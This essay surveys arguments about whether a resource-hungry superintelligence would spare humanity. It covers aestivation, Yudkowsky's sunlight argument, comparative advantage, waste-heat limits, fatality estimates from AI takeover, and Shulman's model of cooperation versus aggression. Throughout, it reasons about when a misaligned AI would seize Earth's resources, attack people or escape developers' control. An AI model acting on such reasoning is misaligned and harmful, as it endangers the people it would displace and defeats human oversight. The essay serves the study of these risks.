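An agent that plans to use resources later still has reason to gather them now, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach and rivals might take whatever it left unguarded. Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilisation to expand first, then settle down and leave machines to protect what it has claimed. They note that a civilisation with a bounded utility function might be content to wait at home, but that this would be risky if more expansive civilisations were around.

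The plan also requires great patience. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a civilisation could pause itself and not experience the wait, but this helps only if it discounts future benefits by the time it experiences, and if it can trust its machines to keep everything safe in the meantime.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason yet to wait for the universe to cool before computing. Today's universe is full of objects at different temperatures, so an agent could run an engine between a hot object and a cold one, use the engine's work to erase bits, and put the resulting disorder into the cold object. The aestivation argument depends on a computer having to release this disorder into the background radiation of space.

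The number of bits it could erase this way depends on how far the two objects are from reaching the same temperature, not on how cold space is. The agent would therefore lose nothing by starting today. Waiting would help only once it controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every such temperature difference. Bennett and colleagues say the same applies to goals that involve moving matter, such as making a galaxy-sized work of art, where friction takes the place of computing errors.

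Their reply strengthens the case for gathering resources early. Even matter that is useless now could help an agent later, for example as walls that trap some of today's background radiation. As the universe cools, the radiation outside would become colder than the trapped radiation, and the agent could use the temperature difference to erase more bits. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has an extra incentive to take control of as much of the universe as possible.

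Both sides rely on simple models of the distant future, and Bennett and colleagues warn that a more realistic treatment of the background radiation could undermine both arguments. They also note that computing faster creates more friction. An agent short of energy but not hardware would therefore still have reason to run its computers slowly, even if it had no reason to switch them off.

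## Whether efficient AI would leave more for humans

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* answers an argument he attributes to supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that favours developing AI as fast as possible. The argument is that an AI might want a great deal of energy and matter and still leave Earth alone, since Earth is a tiny part of what it could reach. Whether he is right depends on how much an AI would give up by sparing humans, which better technology can increase or reduce.

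### A two-billionth of the Sun's light

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that fraction of the energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Being able to afford $77 doesn't give Arnault a reason to pay it. Similarly, the AI would have a reason to close the gap, however small the loss, if leaving it open brought nothing the AI valued.

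Yudkowsky intends this only as a reply to the argument from size, and it is a sound one. It shows that a big Solar System doesn't protect humans from an AI that is completely indifferent to them, but not that an AI would be that indifferent. The comparison with Arnault is also a little unfair because humans would be asking to keep sunlight they already have, though that difference would matter only to an AI with some respect for existing claims.

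An AI could use both Earth's resources and those elsewhere. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, compares humans living alongside such an AI to chimpanzees living alongside humans. People have plenty of other land, and many want to protect chimpanzees, but they keep clearing chimpanzees' forests for wood and farmland.

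How much the AI would give up depends on what it wants and on how much of Earth it would leave to humans:

| What the AI gives up | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people, at 100 watts each | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | The Sun's output |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The Sun's output |
| Earth's matter | About half | The mass of the four rocky planets |

The first row is a minimum because crops turn only a small part of the light they receive into food. The last row is a problem for the argument from size. An AI that mainly wanted sunlight would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth, but one that wanted rock and metal would lose about half the matter in the inner planets. Earth would be a small share of that AI's supply only once it could mine the giant planets, the Sun or other stars.

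### How efficiency changes the cost

More efficient machines don't change Earth's share of sunlight, which depends only on Earth's size and distance from the Sun. They change what the AI could do with it. In the demand model, one more unit of output is worth Q^(−ρ), where Q is output and ρ is the curvature. Giving up a small share f of its resources costs the AI about f × Q units of output, so:

cost of sparing humans ≈ f × Q × Q^(−ρ) = f × Q^(1−ρ)

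If the AI already has all the other resources within reach, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises Q about tenfold. The cost then changes as follows:

| Curvature | Cost of sparing humans after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| ρ = 0 (linear) | 10 times as high |
| ρ = 0.5 | 3.2 times as high |
| ρ = 1 | Unchanged |
| ρ = 2 | A tenth |
| ρ = 3 | A hundredth |

The dividing line is at ρ = 1, as it was for the agent's own demand, and for the same reason.

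Suppose a linear AI could make 10¹⁵ paperclips a day with the Sun's whole output. Leaving Earth its sunlight would mean making 450,000 fewer paperclips a day. If the AI values human survival as much as a million paperclips a day, it leaves Earth the sunlight. Once it becomes ten times as efficient, it could make 4.5 million paperclips a day with that sunlight, so it takes it, even though it values human survival as much as before. With ρ at 2, an AI that would have taken the sunlight before the improvement might leave it afterward.

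Acquiring more stars wouldn't change the linear AI's decision, because Earth's sunlight would still be worth the same number of paperclips. It matters whether an AI's concern for humans is worth a fixed number of points or a fixed share of whatever it owns. A billionth of a galaxy with a hundred billion stars is a hundred stars, so an AI that always set aside a billionth of its resources for humans could leave Earth its sunlight at any level of efficiency.

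Technology can also reduce f by meeting human needs with fewer resources. For a linear AI, a tenfold cut in the energy people need would exactly cancel the effect of a tenfold gain in the AI's efficiency.

### Why trade might not pay for the sunlight

If an AI didn't care about humans, they might still pay for their sunlight by working for it. People who expect this often appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's finding that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each need 30 hotdogs and 30 buns:

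| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both buns and hotdogs faster than Sylvania, but its lead is bigger in buns. It makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, which saves both countries time.

Ricardo's result compares trading with leaving each other alone. As *Comparative advantage and AI* points out, it doesn't rule out one side doing even better by killing the other and taking its property. If the hours in the table were hours of sunlight on a solar panel instead of hours of work, Freedonia could seize the 45 hours that Sylvania uses and make 75 hotdogs with them. Trade brings it only 15 hotdogs, in exchange for 30 buns.

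*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that a country in Ricardo's model can refuse a trade and support itself, whereas horses never had that choice. Past trade doesn't offer much protection either, since European colonists traded with Native Americans and still took most of their land.

Human work might also earn too little to live on, even if no AI stole anything. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee wages above subsistence. Suppose a day of human work is worth $5 to AI companies, while the land that grows a day's food could instead power $20 worth of computing. People could find work, but their wages wouldn't buy enough food. If chips became ten times as efficient and the price of computing held steady, that land could power $200 worth. If the price of computing instead fell more than tenfold, the land would become cheaper.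 Landowners could live well on rent if land rose in value, as long as AIs respected their ownership.

An AI strong enough to take everything might still choose to tax people instead, just as a ruler who expects to stay in power has reason not to ruin the taxpayers. But this protects people only while their taxes are worth more to the AI than what it could produce itself with the same land and energy. As the AI becomes more efficient, people have to produce more to meet that condition. Competition between several AIs would help people who could move somewhere with lower taxes, but not those whose work was of no use to any AI.

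### While the machines are on Earth

An AI whose machines are all on Earth has to share the planet's electricity and land with people. The Sun's total output is irrelevant to it, and f could be a large fraction.

AI also has to share the planet's capacity to lose heat with humans. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect waste heat to become the main limit on AI growth within decades. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 18 trillion watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If energy use grew a hundredfold using nuclear or fossil fuels, the waste heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Another hundredfold increase would release as much heat as Earth receives from the sun and make the surface uninhabitable.

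Data centres are very far below these levels. Their electricity use averaged about 47 billion watts in 2024, and at their recent growth of 12% a year they would take more than 90 years to reach the first. An automated industry that doubled its energy use every year would take about 15 years. Until then, conflicts over power and land are more likely than conflicts over heat.

Zhu and Zhu think that AI could at first save more energy than it uses, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships. They say society could then put all of the saving into more computing (a rebound of 100%), keep part of it (a rebound below 100%), or expand computing until Earth could barely get rid of the heat (backfire). They also say the Jevons paradox guarantees market pressure to use up the saving. Most estimates of economy-wide rebound are below 100%, so "guarantees" is too strong, but those estimates come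 from economies in which people do most of the buying.

Technology could make this period less dangerous by reducing what people and machines have to compete for. If greenhouses could feed a city from a tenth of the farmland, AI companies could put solar panels on much of the rest without anyone going hungry. Substitutes can ease shortages of materials, as when power companies use aluminium instead of copper for overhead lines. But they can also shift the competition to other resources, such as the large amount of electricity needed to smelt aluminium.

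But technology also makes more of Earth worth taking. An AI with fusion power, for example, would have a new reason to want the oceans, because seawater contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that can be used as fuel. Fusing all of it would release enough energy to meet humanity's present needs for billions of years.

Better technology can also make it easier for AIs to take resources. While AIs need people to run power stations and chip factories, harming those people would disrupt the AIs' own supply of power and chips. Robots that could do the same work would remove that deterrent, and better weapons or surveillance would make fighting less risky for the AIs. The most dangerous time may therefore come when AIs no longer need human workers but still can't get most of their resources from space.

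### Once machines can work in space

Space offers far more sunlight than Earth and far more room to get rid of heat. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would yield only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a day. Zhu and Zhu favour moving data centres into orbit to keep their heat away from Earth. But each one would need several square kilometres of radiators and would have to run long enough to make up for the heat released by its launch.

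An AI might expand into space too late to spare humans. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the expansion would begin on Earth, so even an AI that needed only a few solar systems might wreck the planet while getting started. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers pollution from very fast industrial growth a more plausible danger than an AI blocking the Sun.

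Efficient technology could reduce this danger. If an AI can start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, it needs very little from Earth. An AI that first had to build thousands of large rockets would do much more damage. However, an AI that could leave with a small payload might still strip Earth if that let it expand slightly sooner.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how much an AI would lose by avoiding that damage. He thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The resources it could eventually reach will last for billions of years, so he puts the loss at well under a billionth of the total. Protecting Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people in shelters,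 but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take about a trillionth.

These figures depend on the AI being patient. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a month's delay reduces the value of everything the AI hopes to get by about 0.25%, which is 2.5 million times a billionth. Even at 0.1% a year, the reduction is about 0.008%. Greenblatt recognises that impatience would undermine his argument, but adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

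### Whether slight concern would be enough

An AI wouldn't need to care much about humans to spare them. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, so even a very weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and people regularly pay more than that for things they hardly care about.

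In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano argues that humans care at least a little about what weaker creatures want, and that it would be overconfident to assume AIs won't. Soares replies that a slight preference is unlikely to take the form humans need. He says he might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them become creatures that understood friendship. An AI might similarly prefer an improved version of humanity to the existing one. Christiano answers that anyone really trying to help would notice that people object to being killed.

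Another participant asks why an AI with a trillionth of its motivation devoted to kindness wouldn't have another trillionth devoted to enjoying power over others. Christiano accepts that an AI might have harmful preferences about humans, but disputes the claim that it would have no preferences about them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the book's website, warns that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% kind.

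Christiano is right that if leaving resources for humans means giving up very little, the AI's preferences matter more than its need for resources. But neither side has much evidence about what those preferences would be. If a slight concern for humans is worth a fixed number of points to an AI with ρ below 1, that concern could also stop being enough as the AI grows more efficient.

Competition could also increase what an AI gives up by sparing humans. An AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by delaying a month, but an AI in a race might lose most of its resources to faster competitors. Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* says that AIs may design many generations of successors before any of them is powerful enough to decide humanity's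 fate, and that competition could remove a slight concern for humans during that time. Faster technology would shorten the delay needed to protect people, but it could also increase how much an AI in a race loses with each day of delay.

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, there is roughly an 85% chance they would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone else, such as aliens they met later, would reward them for it. He sees about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. After also accounting for deaths during the takeover and for AIs that actively want to harm people, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at roughly 25%.

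In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects about 89% of people to die in the same situation. He thinks an AI is unlikely to kill people merely as a side effect of building factories, because they would fight back. He expects either few deaths or extinction. If he is right, the price of sunlight matters less than whether the AI sees people as a threat.

Both estimates are guesses, as their authors acknowledge. They also assume that a takeover has already happened, so they don't show how likely one is.

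### Shulman's comparison of cooperation and aggression

An AI that isn't sure of winning has another reason to spare humans, since it could lose everything if an attack failed. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that such an AI would compare its expected payoffs from cooperation, successful aggression and failed aggression. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and cooperation v, the AI attacks only if its chance of success exceeds v.

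Shulman suggests building AIs whose demand for resources humans could easily meet, in case nobody can make AIs that are reliably safe. Humans could also credibly commit to narrow the gap between the rewards of cooperation and of successful aggression.

The effect of efficiency again depends on the AI's goal. Suppose cooperation gives an AI 1 unit of energy, successful aggression gives it 1,000 and failed aggression gives it none. The next table shows how likely success must be before the AI attacks, if its utility is linear or if it is the bounded function 1 − e^(−Q).

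| Output per unit of energy | Linear AI attacks above | Bounded AI attacks above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 99.3% |

Efficiency doesn't change the linear AI's choice between peace and war, because it multiplies the rewards of both equally. The bounded AI becomes much easier to satisfy, since one unit of energy, a thousandth of what is available, gives it nearly everything it wants.

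*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares satisfying these preferences to feeding people. Hunger is a strong motive that humans evolved, but it causes little trouble where food is cheap. The danger comes when developers leave an AI no way to get what it wants except by escaping their control.

Better technology could also raise the AI's chance of winning. If the bounded AI produced 5 units of output per unit of energy and new weapons raised its chance of success from 60% to 99.9%, it would attack despite being almost satisfied. *Risk-Averse AIs* also acknowledges that small payments can't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to win.

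However, Thornley and MacAskill expect less powerful AIs to come first, and an AI still in training may not know whether an apparent chance to take over is a test. They suggest paying those AIs to reveal any misaligned goals and to help make later systems safe, while trying to take over is still risky for the AIs.
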